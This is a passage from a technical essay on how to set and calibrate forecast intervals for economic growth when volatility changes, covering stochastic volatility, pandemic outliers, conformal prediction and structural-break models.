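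The damage was greatest for forecasts made well before the crisis. For British growth eight quarters ahead, adding stochastic volatility to an autoregression improved the average log score by 0.27 if the evaluation stopped in 2007, but worsened it by 2.87 if the evaluation included the crisis. The log score penalises very unexpected outcomes so heavily that a few quarters could produce that result. The continuous ranked probability score changed far less.

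Clark and Ravazzolo also tried versions in which the variance tends to return to a long-run level. If the log variance follows a random walk, a calm economy is as likely to become calmer as to become more volatile. If the variance instead tends to revert to its average, a forecaster in a calm period will widen the intervals for two years ahead by more than the longer horizon alone requires. In the British vector autoregression, a strongly reverting variance reduced the eight-quarter loss from 1.15 to 0.09, but without the crisis the random walk had scored about 0.2 better. Reversion therefore made the intervals slightly worse in most years but limited the losses in a crisis.

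Almost all of these tests cover the years after volatility had fallen, so they show that the models can narrow an interval after a lasting fall and widen it after a temporary rise. They do not show how the models would handle a lasting rise in American growth volatility, because none has occurred since real-time data began. The calculations above suggest that a stochastic volatility model would respond fairly quickly, but they rely on the model's own assumptions.

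### Correct coverage with clustered misses

An interval can have the right average coverage even when the outcomes that fall outside it cluster in time. In Diebold and colleagues' tests, the random-walk version covered 73% of outcomes for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead, close to the nominal 70%. But Christoffersen's independence statistic was 13.6, above the 3.84 threshold for rejection. For output growth the statistic was 0.04, so there was no sign of clustering.

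The cause was probably the forecast at the centre of the interval. The Federal Reserve tends to change interest rates in a series of steps in the same direction, and a model that adjusts slowly to such a series will make several errors in a row with the same sign. A better estimate of the variance can make the interval wide enough on average, but it can't correct a centre that stays too high or too low for a year. Clark's results also fit this explanation, since even with stochastic volatility, successive errors for the federal funds rate, scaled by their expected size, had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5.

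Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues found another example. In one version of their model, the 68% interval for the federal funds rate one quarter ahead covered 73% of outcomes, with an independence statistic of 9.1. The growth intervals again showed no significant clustering at this horizon. Eight quarters ahead, the standard version's interval for the federal funds rate covered 70% of outcomes, with an independence statistic of 41. That statistic is hard to interpret because eight-quarter forecasts overlap, so even good ones will miss in runs. Their separate coverage tests are unreliable, since they reject the growth interval that contained exactly 68% of outcomes, but the independence test does not depend on the nominal level.

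As with other misses, the side of the interval on which a cluster falls helps to show whether the point forecasts or the variance is wrong.

Flexible models can also make intervals too wide. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues' standard model used two lags, meaning it predicted from the two previous quarters, and had 36 coefficients that could drift. With five lags it had 84, and the coverage of its 68% intervals for growth rose to 78% one quarter ahead, 95% a year ahead and 99% two years ahead. The intervals two years ahead were more than three times as wide as with two lags. Every drifting coefficient adds uncertainty about the future, and 84 are far too many to estimate well from quarterly data. Letting only the variance change is usually a safer way to set an interval's width.

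Their theoretical results also suggest caution in treating a drifting estimate as a new regime. They showed that a structural model with fixed rules can produce changing coefficients and variances if its relationships are nonlinear, for instance if firms react more strongly to bad news when credit is scarce. The variance might then return to its old level as conditions improve, without any change in how the economy works.

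### One extreme quarter or a new regime

The pandemic exposed a weakness that could not appear in these studies, because their data end earlier. A standard stochastic volatility model assumes that each error is normally distributed, with a variance that changes over time. By the standards of 1984–2014, a fall of 8% in a quarter is about 14 standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. The model can therefore fit the fall only with an enormous rise in the variance. Since the log variance follows a random walk, the model then forecasts that the rise will last.

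Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 0.6 points around a mean of 0.66%. Output then falls by 8% in one quarter and rises by 8% in the next, after which growth is as calm as before. With φ at 0.035, the estimate of volatility would be roughly four times its old level after the second extreme quarter. It would still be nearly three times that level after two calm years, and twice that level after three. The estimate falls slowly because even a very volatile economy has some quiet quarters, so small errors are weak evidence against a high variance.

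The same problem arises more mechanically in GARCH, because the squared error enters the next variance directly. With the parameters used above, the estimate of volatility would rise to almost six times its old level and would still be about two and a half times too high after two calm years. A regime-switching model would recover quickly if one of its regimes were volatile enough to account for both quarters, but no forecaster could have estimated such a regime from recent data.

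Extreme quarters can also distort the point forecasts. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) notes that an outlier can substantially change a linear model's estimates. For example, suppose growth over 120 quarters has a correlation of 0.3 between one quarter and the next. Adding the two pandemic quarters changes the ordinary regression estimate of that relationship to about −0.3, so the model would predict that good quarters tend to follow bad ones. Stochastic volatility limits this distortion by giving volatile quarters less weight. The paper proposes regression trees, which split the data into groups with similar conditions and can put the pandemic quarters in their own group.

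### Three remedies and what they assume

Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed scaling up the size of the shocks temporarily. In a simple quarterly version, the forecaster multiplies σ by a separate factor in each of the two extreme quarters, and then lets the factor decay:

factor after k more quarters = 1 + (s − 1) × ρ^k

where s is the factor in the second extreme quarter and ρ is the rate of decay. If s is 12 and ρ is 0.5, shocks are still about 1.7 times their normal size a year later, and have practically returned to normal after two years. This assumes that the forecaster knows when the episode began and that it was a unique event. Uncertainty fades at an estimated rate, and the model includes no chance of another such episode.

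Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark, Massimiliano Marcellino and Elmar Mertens instead added an outlier term to stochastic volatility. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) describes a version of it:

growth in quarter t = m_t + o_t × √h_t × ε_t

The value of o_t is 1 in ordinary quarters, but in rare quarters it is greater than 2 and the shock is correspondingly larger. The log variance still follows a random walk, but it no longer has to account for a single extreme error. Outliers are independent in the model, so an extreme quarter does not widen the next interval or change the small probability of another outlier.

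Outliers mainly affect intervals with high nominal levels. If one quarter in every hundred has a shock ten times the normal size, a 90% interval needs to be about 2% wider than it would be without outliers, a 99% interval 18% wider, and a 99.5% interval more than twice as wide. Allowing for outliers therefore matters most to someone who uses the interval to judge how bad a very rare slump could be.

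Evidence from data before the pandemic is mixed on the value of the outlier term. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* found that the term helped account for rare extreme observations even in those data. Clark and colleagues tried a similar term on the survey errors up to 2017. It reduced the influence of some outliers on the estimated volatility but had little effect on the accuracy of the intervals.

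The simplest remedy, which Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song proposed, is to drop the extreme observations from the pandemic when estimating the model. This assumes that those months carry no information about how the economy normally behaves. The coefficients and the variance stay close to their earlier values, so intervals for an ordinary year such as 2023 are about right. But the same intervals would have been far too narrow in the summer of 2020, when the next quarter was unusually hard to predict, and they don't allow for another shock of that kind.

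| Treatment | Assumption about the shock's return | Interval issued in mid-2020 | Interval issued after several calm years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility, no adjustment | High volatility lasts until calm data bring it down | Very wide | Still too wide |
| Temporary scaling | Fades at an estimated rate, then never returns | Wide | Normal |
| Outlier term | Gone by the next quarter, but can return at any time | Close to normal | Normal, with wider extremes |
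| Dropping the observations | Never returns | Normal | Normal |

The outlier term fits 2020 less well than it may seem, because the fall and the rebound came in consecutive quarters. If an outlier and a lasting switch to very high volatility each have a 1% chance of starting in any quarter, the two explanations are about equally likely after one extreme quarter. After a second, a lasting switch is about 100 times as likely, because a second independent outlier would be another 1% event. Calm quarters would quickly reverse these odds. If the new regime had a standard deviation of 8 points, each ordinary quarter would divide the odds in its favour by about eight, and after four they would be about 40 to 1 against it.

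During that year, a forecaster has to rely partly on knowledge from outside the growth data. In 2020 the cause was obvious and lockdowns would clearly end at some point, so temporary scaling was sensible for the next few intervals. In a financial crisis, it is much harder to tell how long the turbulence will last. Unadjusted stochastic volatility is then a reasonable default, because intervals that are wide during a crisis do less harm than narrow ones. The forecaster can reconsider the extreme quarters once the economy has been calm for a year.

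## Correcting intervals from their own misses

The models in the previous section set an interval's width from assumptions about how errors are distributed and how their variance changes. Conformal prediction uses the ranked sizes of past forecast errors instead, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a distribution. Newer versions also adjust the width according to how often recent outcomes have fallen outside the interval.

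### Split conformal prediction

The basic method has four steps:

1. Fit the forecasting model to the earlier part of the record.
2. Use it to forecast the n later outcomes, and note the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort these sizes and take the one whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. As before, α is the stated miss rate.
4. Add that amount to the next point forecast, and subtract it, to get the ends of the interval.

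For a 90% interval with 39 past errors, the forecaster uses the 36th smallest. Suppose the past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The next error is then equally likely to have any of the 40 possible ranks, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being among the lowest 36. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in general, a 1 − α interval based on n past errors has coverage of at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are the same size, less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds even if the forecasting model is poor, although a poor model makes the intervals wide.

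The method needs at least 9 past errors for a 90% interval and 99, or almost 25 years of quarterly data, for a 99% interval. With fewer, the required rank doesn't exist and the interval is infinite. The coverage guarantee is an average over all the sets of past errors a forecaster might have had. For nine in ten sets of 39 errors, the true coverage of a 90% interval will be between 81% and 96%. That range is only slightly wider than the 82% to 95% a forecaster would get by estimating a standard deviation from 40 normally distributed errors.

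Ranks also make the interval less sensitive to extreme quarters. In the earlier example, the two pandemic quarters doubled the standard deviation of a thirty-year record. They would widen a conformal 90% interval by only about 5%, because they count as the two largest errors however large they are. But a 99% interval would use the largest error in the record and extend more than 8 points either side of the forecast.

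### Why a break in variance removes the guarantee

After a break in variance, the errors are no longer exchangeable. If volatility fell in 1984, swapping an error from 1975 with one from 1990 would typically put a large error in the calm era and a small one in the volatile era. A conformal interval built from a long record of normally distributed errors from the old regime would then miss its nominal coverage by as much as an interval based on the old standard deviation.

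Barber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with data on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Standard nominal 90% conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and coverage was low for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. Shuffling the observations into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

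### Giving recent errors more weight

One remedy is to give older errors less weight. An error from j quarters ago gets a weight of ρ^j, where ρ is slightly below 1. The next error, still unknown, gets a weight of 1 and counts as infinitely large. The forecaster divides each weight by the total, then adds up the weights from the smallest error upwards until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at which this happens sets the interval's width.

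With ρ at 0.99, the coverage of the electricity intervals rose from 85.2% to 89.0%. When Barber and colleagues also used the weights to refit the forecasting model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the unweighted ones, because better point forecasts had made the errors smaller.

They also proved a limit on how much coverage a change can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − sum of (w_i × d_i)

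Here w_i is past error i's share of the total weight. The distance d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the errors would change if error i and the next error swapped places, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If the errors are independent and the last break was k quarters ago, the loss is at most ρ^k.

When ρ is 0.95, coverage could fall short by up to 36 percentage points five years after a break, 13 points after ten years and 2 points after twenty. When ρ is 0.99, the limits are 82, 67 and 45 points, which are too large to be useful to a forecaster of quarterly growth.

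The actual loss of coverage is usually much smaller, because the bound allows for any kind of change. Suppose volatility doubled five years ago and the errors are normal. With ρ at 0.95, a weighted 90% interval would cover about 85% of outcomes, ignoring sampling noise, while the bound guarantees only 54%. Discounting squared errors at the same rate would give 84%. Weighting therefore makes a conformal interval adapt about as fast as ordinary discounting, with the advantage that it doesn't require normal errors.

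High nominal levels rule out fast forgetting. In a long record, the unknown next error has 1 − ρ of the total weight, and the interval is infinite if that share exceeds α. A 90% interval therefore needs a ρ of at least 0.9, and a 99% interval at least 0.99. At 0.99, the worst-case loss takes 57 years to fall to 10 points.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed using the misses themselves. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, α_t, which can differ from the stated rate α, and sets the interval in quarter t from the 1 − α_t quantile of past error sizes. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

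α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. A hit raises the working miss rate and so narrows the next interval, while a miss lowers it and widens the next interval.

Over T quarters, the share of misses differs from α by no more than

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

The proof is short. If α_t falls below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit and α_t rises. If α_t rises above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and α_t falls. So α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it moves each quarter by γ times the difference between α and miss_t, the sum of those differences stays bounded however long the record is.

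This holds for any sequence of outcomes, with any number of breaks, but it guarantees only average coverage over the long run. A method with 85% coverage in one half-century and 95% in the next would satisfy it. With a starting rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the limit on the gap between average and target coverage is 24 percentage points after 20 years of quarterly data, 6 points after 80 years and 1 point only after 475 years.

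Long-run coverage can also be right when few of the individual intervals are the right width. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the working rate might swing between values far too high and far too low, with the errors cancelling in the average.

### What the rule does with quarterly growth

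For example, a forecaster might use a nominal 90% interval with a step size of 0.05. Freezing the set of past errors at the time of the break, so that only the working miss rate α_t changes, isolates the effect of the rule. Each hit raises α_t by half a percentage point and each miss lowers it by 4.5 points, so one miss undoes nine hits.

If volatility halves, the right interval is half as wide. About 41% of the old errors would have fallen outside it, so the working rate has to rise from 10% to 41%. Each hit raises the rate by half a point, so this takes about 62 hits in a row, or more than 15 years, and any misses make it take longer. On the average path for normal errors, the interval is still about 58% too wide after five years and 16% too wide after 62 quarters. This is slow, but an 80-quarter rolling window would be 29% too wide at the same point.

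If volatility doubles, about 41% of outcomes fall outside the old interval, so the first two misses take about five quarters on average. Two misses and three hits lower the working rate from 10% to 2.5%, which widens the interval by about 36%. A third miss pushes the rate below zero, and the interval is then infinite for about a year, until enough hits bring the rate back up.

The rule can't settle at the right width in this case. Only one in a thousand old errors was larger than the interval now needs to be, so the correct working rate would be 0.1%, but a single hit moves the rate by 0.5 percentage points. The interval therefore alternates between infinite and too narrow, which is the kind of cancellation Bastani and colleagues had in mind.

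A smaller step would make the interval steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 for daily share prices, which give about 250 outcomes a year. With quarterly data, an interval using that step would need about 620 straight hits, or 155 years, to adapt after volatility halved. But a step of 0.05 is disruptive in a stable economy, because one miss widens a correct interval by 17% and two in a row widen it by 57%.

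In practice, forecasters should roll the set of past errors forward rather than freeze it. The set then gradually fills with errors from the new regime, and the working rate can return towards 10%. Dividing each error by the volatility a model had predicted for that date helps even more. If the model is roughly right, the scaled errors have a similar distribution in calm and volatile times, so the rule has only small mistakes to correct.

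Gibbs and Candès scaled the errors with a GARCH model in their tests on share prices. They showed results for four of the twelve shares they examined, chosen because a fixed miss rate had clearly failed for them. With scaled errors, coverage over two-year stretches varied around 90% by about as much as would be expected from chance alone, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. With the same updating rule but unscaled errors, coverage moved much further from 90%. Conformal updating therefore seems to work best when it corrects a variance model rather than replaces one.

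### Several step sizes and other refinements

A single step size is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how large or frequent breaks will be. In their second paper, Gibbs and Candès ran eight versions of the rule at once, with steps from 0.001 to 0.128. They averaged the eight working rates, giving more weight to versions that had recently done well. The weighting gradually discounted older performance, so the method could switch to larger steps after an abrupt change and return to smaller ones later.

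In a simulation, large shifts began abruptly and later stopped. An earlier method that gave equal weight to all past performance was slow to increase its step size when the shifts began, and never reduced it after they ended. The newer method adjusted its step size in both directions, but was slightly less accurate than the older one when nothing changed. Its theoretical guarantee covers shorter stretches of time as well as the whole record. But Gibbs and Candès tuned the method for stretches of 500 observations, or 125 years of quarterly growth data.

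Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, describes two other approaches. One is to use strongly adaptive methods, which run many versions of the rule with different start dates and durations, so that some use only recent data. These methods aim to perform well over every stretch of the record, short or long.

PID control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats, changes the width directly. With e_t equal to miss_t − α, the next width is

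base width + k_P × e_t + k_I × (sum of all e so far) + k_D × (e_t − e_(t−1))

The first correction responds to the latest outcome, the second to an accumulated excess or shortage of misses, and the third to a change from one period to the next. The constants k_P, k_I and k_D set their respective strengths.

All these rules narrow the interval less after a hit than they widen it after a miss, because a hit is only weak evidence that a 90% interval is too wide. Combining several step sizes can speed up the response, but only one new outcome arrives each quarter.

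### A comparison on 48 economic series

Oancea compared seven methods on 48 series: inflation in the euro area and each of the 27 EU countries, 13 American economic and energy series, and 7 daily financial series. The series did not include GDP growth; the closest substitutes were industrial production, employment and retail sales. All seven methods used the same point forecasts, from a model that combines many small decision trees.

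Oancea's own method weights each past error by the product of four factors. The first shrinks as the error ages. The second is larger if conditions at the time resembled recent conditions in general, the third if the predictors had values close to today's, and the fourth if a statistical model assigns that date and today to the same regime. The method also scales each error by its predicted size and adjusts the working miss rate with several step sizes.

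The table shows results for nominal 90% intervals one period ahead. For both ranks, 1 is best, meaning the lowest interval score or the narrowest intervals.

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage on worst series | Series below 80% | Average rank, interval score | Average rank, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 | 3.10 | 5.60 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 | 4.38 | 5.52 |
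| Adaptive, several step sizes | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
| PID control | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 | 4.52 | 3.94 |
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 | 5.56 | 2.06 |

Oancea's method came closest to 90% coverage, but its intervals were among the widest. The strongly adaptive method's intervals were about a fifth narrower, and it had the best interval score on 32 of the 48 series, but its coverage fell below 85% on 20 series, compared with 10 for Oancea's method. An institution that must defend a published 90% coverage level might accept Oancea's wider intervals, while one that cares about the interval score would prefer the strongly adaptive method.

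The adaptive method with several step sizes is a strong competitor to both. It did as well on its worst series as Oancea's method did on its own worst, its intervals were generally narrower, and the difference in calibration was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Some of the variation between series is due to chance. Most of the inflation series had 84 test months, and over that many months the measured coverage of even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. The 28 inflation series are also far from independent, because they all went through the same surge.

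That surge, from 2021 to 2023, was the main test of an abrupt change. Oancea reports that the new method had the highest coverage during it, and illustrates this with charts for Germany and Romania, but gives no coverage figures for those months alone, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The new method's intervals widened as soon as conditions stopped resembling the past, while the method with several step sizes widened its intervals only after misses had accumulated. Over the whole test period, the new method's coverage on the inflation series was about 88%.

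For forecasts twelve months ahead, coverage fell to 84% for Oancea's method, 82% for several step sizes and 79% for the strongly adaptive method. The two simplest methods, split conformal and the rolling window, had the best interval scores at this horizon. Oancea's method also produced some infinite intervals, up to 17% of them on one series, and the average scores leave these out. Because each outcome arrives a year after the forecast, the adaptive rules may be correcting for conditions that have already passed. A forecaster of growth over the coming year would face the same delay and have fewer outcomes to learn from.

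### Which parts of the method mattered

Oancea removed one component at a time and measured how much the interval score worsened.

| Component removed | Interval score worse by | Average gap from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6 points |
| Adjustment of the working miss rate | 11.8% | 5.1 points |
| Scaling by predicted error size | 11.9% | 3.0 points |
| Lower weight for older errors | 4.6% | 3.6 points |
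| Similarity to recent conditions | 0.7% | 2.7 points |
| Same regime | 0.7% | 2.6 points |
| Closeness of the predictors | 0.2% | 2.5 points |

Correcting the intervals from their own misses did the most to keep coverage near 90%. Scaling the errors improved the score the most but had little effect on coverage. Both are standard techniques that a forecaster could add to a simpler method. Discounting old errors helped moderately, and the three similarity weights, though elaborate, contributed very little.

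Improving the point forecasts may help more than refining the weights. Oancea repeated the comparison with five forecasting models. A linear autoregression was the most accurate, and with it the strongly adaptive method's coverage rose to 89.1%, only one percentage point below that of Oancea's method.

The results for the weighting were even less favourable on simulated data. In one simulation, the mean jumped and the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.8 at the same time. Split conformal coverage fell to 52%, while the basic adaptive rule and Oancea's method both stayed at about 90%. But Oancea's method had a worse interval score than every other method except split conformal, and its average rank on that score across all seven simulations was the worst. Each test ran for 900 periods, or 225 years of quarterly data, so good average coverage is weak evidence of good coverage in the first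 decade after a break.

### What short modern series can show about 1945

Most of Oancea's inflation tests run from 2019 to 2025, and the longest of the American tests begins in 1998, well after the Great Moderation started. These series therefore contain temporary surges in volatility and some calmer stretches, but no fall in the volatility of growth as large and lasting as those after 1945 and 1984. They are fairly good evidence of how the methods respond when errors suddenly grow, but weak evidence of how long the intervals would stay too wide after a lasting fall in volatility.

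The second problem is harder for these rules. By Gadea and colleagues' figures, the standard deviation of quarterly growth fell from 2.92 to 1.18 points after the war. With a step size of 0.05 and errors frozen in 1946, the adaptive rule would have needed about 81 straight hits, lasting until about 1967, to narrow its intervals to the right width. Updating the errors or scaling them by a volatility model would have shortened the delay, but its length would then have depended mainly on the window or the model, as it does without conformal prediction.

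*Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) provides a longer test, using monthly American inflation from 1950 to 2025, which includes the volatile 1970s and the calm that followed. The paper mainly develops updating rules that prevent the 80% interval from becoming wider than the 90% one, which can happen when a forecaster adjusts each nominal level separately. The data start too late to cover the postwar stabilisation, and monthly inflation provides three times as many outcomes a year as quarterly growth.

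### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2023, researchers have trained large models on many thousands of time series from different fields. These models can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, and many produce intervals. Their calibration looks promising on general collections of data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested five such models and found that they were better calibrated than the baseline models and did not systematically make intervals too wide or too narrow.

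*$t_0$* (2026) reports similar results for a newer model on 97 forecasting tasks. At each of eleven probability levels, the share of outcomes below the forecast percentile was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated probability. The intervals between percentiles were slightly too narrow. Because these figures pool all the tasks, they could hide intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others, just as an average over two eras can.

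Testing a model on years included in its training data does not show how well it forecasts. Training on revised figures causes a similar problem, because forecasters at the time had only the first estimates. To avoid both problems, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, trained a small model entirely on artificial series. They simulated some of these series from economic models that they had estimated only on data available at each date.

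In real-time tests on American monthly data, this model forecast better than a simple autoregression for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon. That result mainly concerns the centre of an interval, not its width. The evidence on interval coverage comes largely from other kinds of data, and *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the calibration of these models as only partially understood. For now, there is no good basis for trusting their stated 90% coverage for economic growth without checking it.

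A forecaster could do that check with conformal prediction. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) points out that a pretrained model needs no fitting, which leaves most of the record for measuring its errors. With 80 quarters of growth data, that could double the number of errors available, compared with using half the record to fit a model. But the forecaster should use only errors from dates outside the model's training data, because errors from dates inside it tend to be too small and would make the intervals too narrow from the start.

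## Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

The methods covered so far set an interval's width from how volatile growth has been, either recently or in similar conditions. Even if a forecaster knew today's volatility exactly, the width would be right only if the current regime lasted until the forecast date. Volatility could rise or fall before then, but doubling it reduces an interval's coverage far more than halving it increases coverage. An interval with the right width for the current regime is therefore too narrow whenever a break is possible within the forecast horizon.

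### How likely another break is

Gadea and colleagues' record of American growth covers about 140 years and contains two well-supported breaks in variance. If breaks arrive at a constant rate, and the forecaster counts n of them in the record, then

chance of at least one break in h years = 1 − e^(−hn/140)

A forecaster who counts two past breaks would put the chance of another break over twenty years at about 25%. Counting the doubtful break of 1917 as well raises the chance to 35%. Attributing the postwar fall to better statistics, and so counting only 1984, lowers it to 13%.

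| Breaks counted in 140 years | Chance of a break in the next 20 years | Range consistent with the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1% to 49% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% to 59% |
| 3 | 35% | 11% to 67% |

The last column uses a 90% confidence interval for the rate of breaks. With only two or three breaks, we can hardly tell whether they occur every thirty years or every few centuries, and we cannot test the assumption that the rate is constant. The count is probably a little low, because the tests miss small breaks and recent ones.

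All of the lasting changes in volatility since the war have been falls, but a rise would make forecast intervals too narrow. Even after 140 years without a lasting rise, the record is compatible with a chance of up to 35% of one in the next twenty years. Such reversals do happen, as in Japan, where growth became more volatile again in the 1990s.

The chance of a new break in the coming year is only about 1.4%. The tests described earlier need roughly two to five years to detect a doubling of volatility, so there is a further 3% to 7% chance that a break has already happened and nobody has noticed. If half of all breaks raise volatility, the chance that next year's volatility will be well above the forecaster's estimate is around 3%.

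### Mixing two levels of volatility

Suppose the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1 point now, and there is a probability q that it will be 2 points by the forecast date. The forecast distribution is then a mixture of two normal distributions. The interval extends c points either side of the forecast, where c solves

(1 − q) × 2[1 − Φ(c)] + q × 2[1 − Φ(c/2)] = α

The left side is the chance of a miss in each regime, weighted by that regime's probability. For a 90% interval, c is 1.81 if q is 10%, compared with 1.645 if the regime were certain to last.

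| Chance that volatility doubles | Extra width, 90% interval | Extra width, 99% interval | Coverage of an unadjusted 90% interval | Coverage of an unadjusted 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 8% | 89% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 87% | 97.1% |
| 25% | 28% | 60% | 82% | 94.3% |

The possibility of a break matters much more at high nominal levels because extreme outcomes come mainly from the volatile regime. With q at 10%, the volatile regime accounts for 37% of the outcomes outside the widened 90% interval and 93% of those outside the widened 99% interval.

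Using the average variance in the usual formula widens a 90% interval slightly too much and a 99% interval far too little. The average variance here is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, so the standard deviation is 1.14 and every interval widens by 14%.

Forecasters need wider intervals even if volatility is as likely to fall as to rise. If volatility has a 5% chance of doubling and a 5% chance of halving, the 90% interval should be about 3% wider and the 99% interval 14% wider.

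### Learning about the next regime from past ones

The mixture needs a probability for the break and a volatility for the regime that follows. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, estimated both from past regimes. In their model, each regime has its own coefficients and error variance, drawn from a common distribution. The more alike past regimes were, the narrower this distribution is and the more precisely the forecaster can predict the next regime's coefficients and variance. The forecaster estimates the distribution together with the model's other parameters and updates it whenever a new regime appears.

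Let p be the chance that the current regime survives another month. The forecast h months ahead is then

p^h × (forecast from the current regime) + (1 − p^h) × (forecast from new regimes)

where the computer draws the new regimes' parameters from the common distribution. With p at 0.99, a new regime has a weight of only 1% next month but 45% after five years. The full model also allows for several breaks within the horizon.

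Pesaran and colleagues applied this to the American three-month Treasury bill rate, using monthly data from 1947 to the end of 1997. They found six breaks. The standard deviation of the monthly error ranged from about 0.13 percentage points in 1960–1966 to 1.6 points in 1979–1982. They then forecast each of the next sixty months, both with and without allowing for new breaks.

| | No new breaks | New breaks allowed | Expected |
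|---|---|---|---|
| Misses of a 90% interval, 60 months | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| Of which in 2001–2002 | 16 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Root mean squared error (points) | 1.58 | 1.37 | – |

The point forecasts also beat a five-year rolling window, which had a root mean squared error of 2.00. But the gain in coverage is weaker than it looks from the totals. In 1998–2000, the intervals from the model that allowed for breaks missed the outcome in 11 of 36 months, and those from the simpler model in only 5, presumably because drawing on earlier regimes also shifts the centre of the forecast. The whole advantage came from 2001–2002, when interest rates fell steeply. All sixty forecasts also start from December 1997, so they test the models on only one path of interest rates.

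Growth data offer much less to learn from than interest rates. As a rough illustration, take the three eras in Gadea and colleagues' data, with standard deviations of 2.92, 1.18 and 0.60 points, and suppose their logs come from a common normal distribution. If that distribution's mean and spread were known to equal the sample values, the next era's standard deviation would have a 90% chance of lying between 0.35 and 4.7 points. But they must be estimated from only three eras, and allowing for this widens the range to 0.09 to 19 points, which is too wide to be useful. A forecaster who applies this model to growth therefore has to rely heavily on the prior.

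The common distribution also makes the present era unusual, because it is the calmest of the three. With the spread taken as known, the model therefore gives a chance of over 80% that the next regime will be more volatile, a result that a forecaster might not want. In a stochastic volatility model with a random walk, the chance is 50%, and three eras are too few to show which is right.

Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, used a single model in which the number of breaks is unknown. Pesaran and colleagues had fitted a separate model for each number of past breaks and could then weight the models by their probabilities, which came to 82% for six breaks and 18% for seven. In Koop and Potter's model, the length of a regime follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of a break can depend on the regime's age. With a known average of 40 quarters,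 a Poisson distribution puts about 90% of regimes between 30 and 50 quarters, while a constant chance of a break each quarter spreads the same share from 2 to 120. Koop and Potter gave the average length its own distribution, which makes the timing of breaks less rigid.

Koop and Potter reported that the method worked well on American GDP growth and inflation. More important for growth intervals, they detected more breaks than earlier work had, so many that the estimated model resembled one with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility. If volatility changes often and by small amounts, counting two large breaks in 140 years is the wrong way to judge what might happen next.

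The two views imply quite different intervals at long horizons. Under stochastic volatility, with φ at 0.035 as before, there is a 90% chance that volatility in twenty years will be between a quarter and four times its current level. A 90% interval for growth in a single quarter twenty years ahead should then be about 60% wider than today's. If there is instead a one-in-four chance that volatility doubles, the interval should be 28% wider.

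More recently, Li and Yang (2025) combined the two kinds of change in *An Infinite Hidden Markov Model with GARCH for Short-Term Interest Rates*. Their model allows an unlimited number of regimes, so the economy can always enter one it has never been in, and it also lets the variance respond to recent surprises. It produced more accurate density forecasts of the Treasury bill rate than existing models did. This test again used interest rates, which have changed regime far more often than growth has.

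### Intervals for decades ahead

Over several decades, a break is too likely for a forecaster to ignore, but part of its effect averages out. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, constructed intervals for average growth over horizons of up to 75 years. They first reduced the data to the sample average and twelve weighted averages that capture only slow movements. Quarter-to-quarter fluctuations carry little information about average growth over half a century, and a model fitted to them could be misleading.

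The main difficulty is persistence. If growth returns quickly to a fixed mean, good and bad decades cancel out and the interval narrows as the horizon lengthens, but if mean growth wanders, a slow decade may begin a slow half-century. Müller and Watson gave equal prior weight to a range of persistence levels and calculated Bayesian intervals, whose coverage is right on average over that range. They then widened these where necessary to give at least 90% coverage for every pattern of persistence they considered.

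The table gives their 90% intervals for average annual growth in American GDP per head, with data ending in 2014.

| Horizon | Postwar data, Bayesian | Postwar data, enlarged | 1901–2014 data, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3% to 3.7% | 0.3% to 3.7% | −1.4% to 6.2% |
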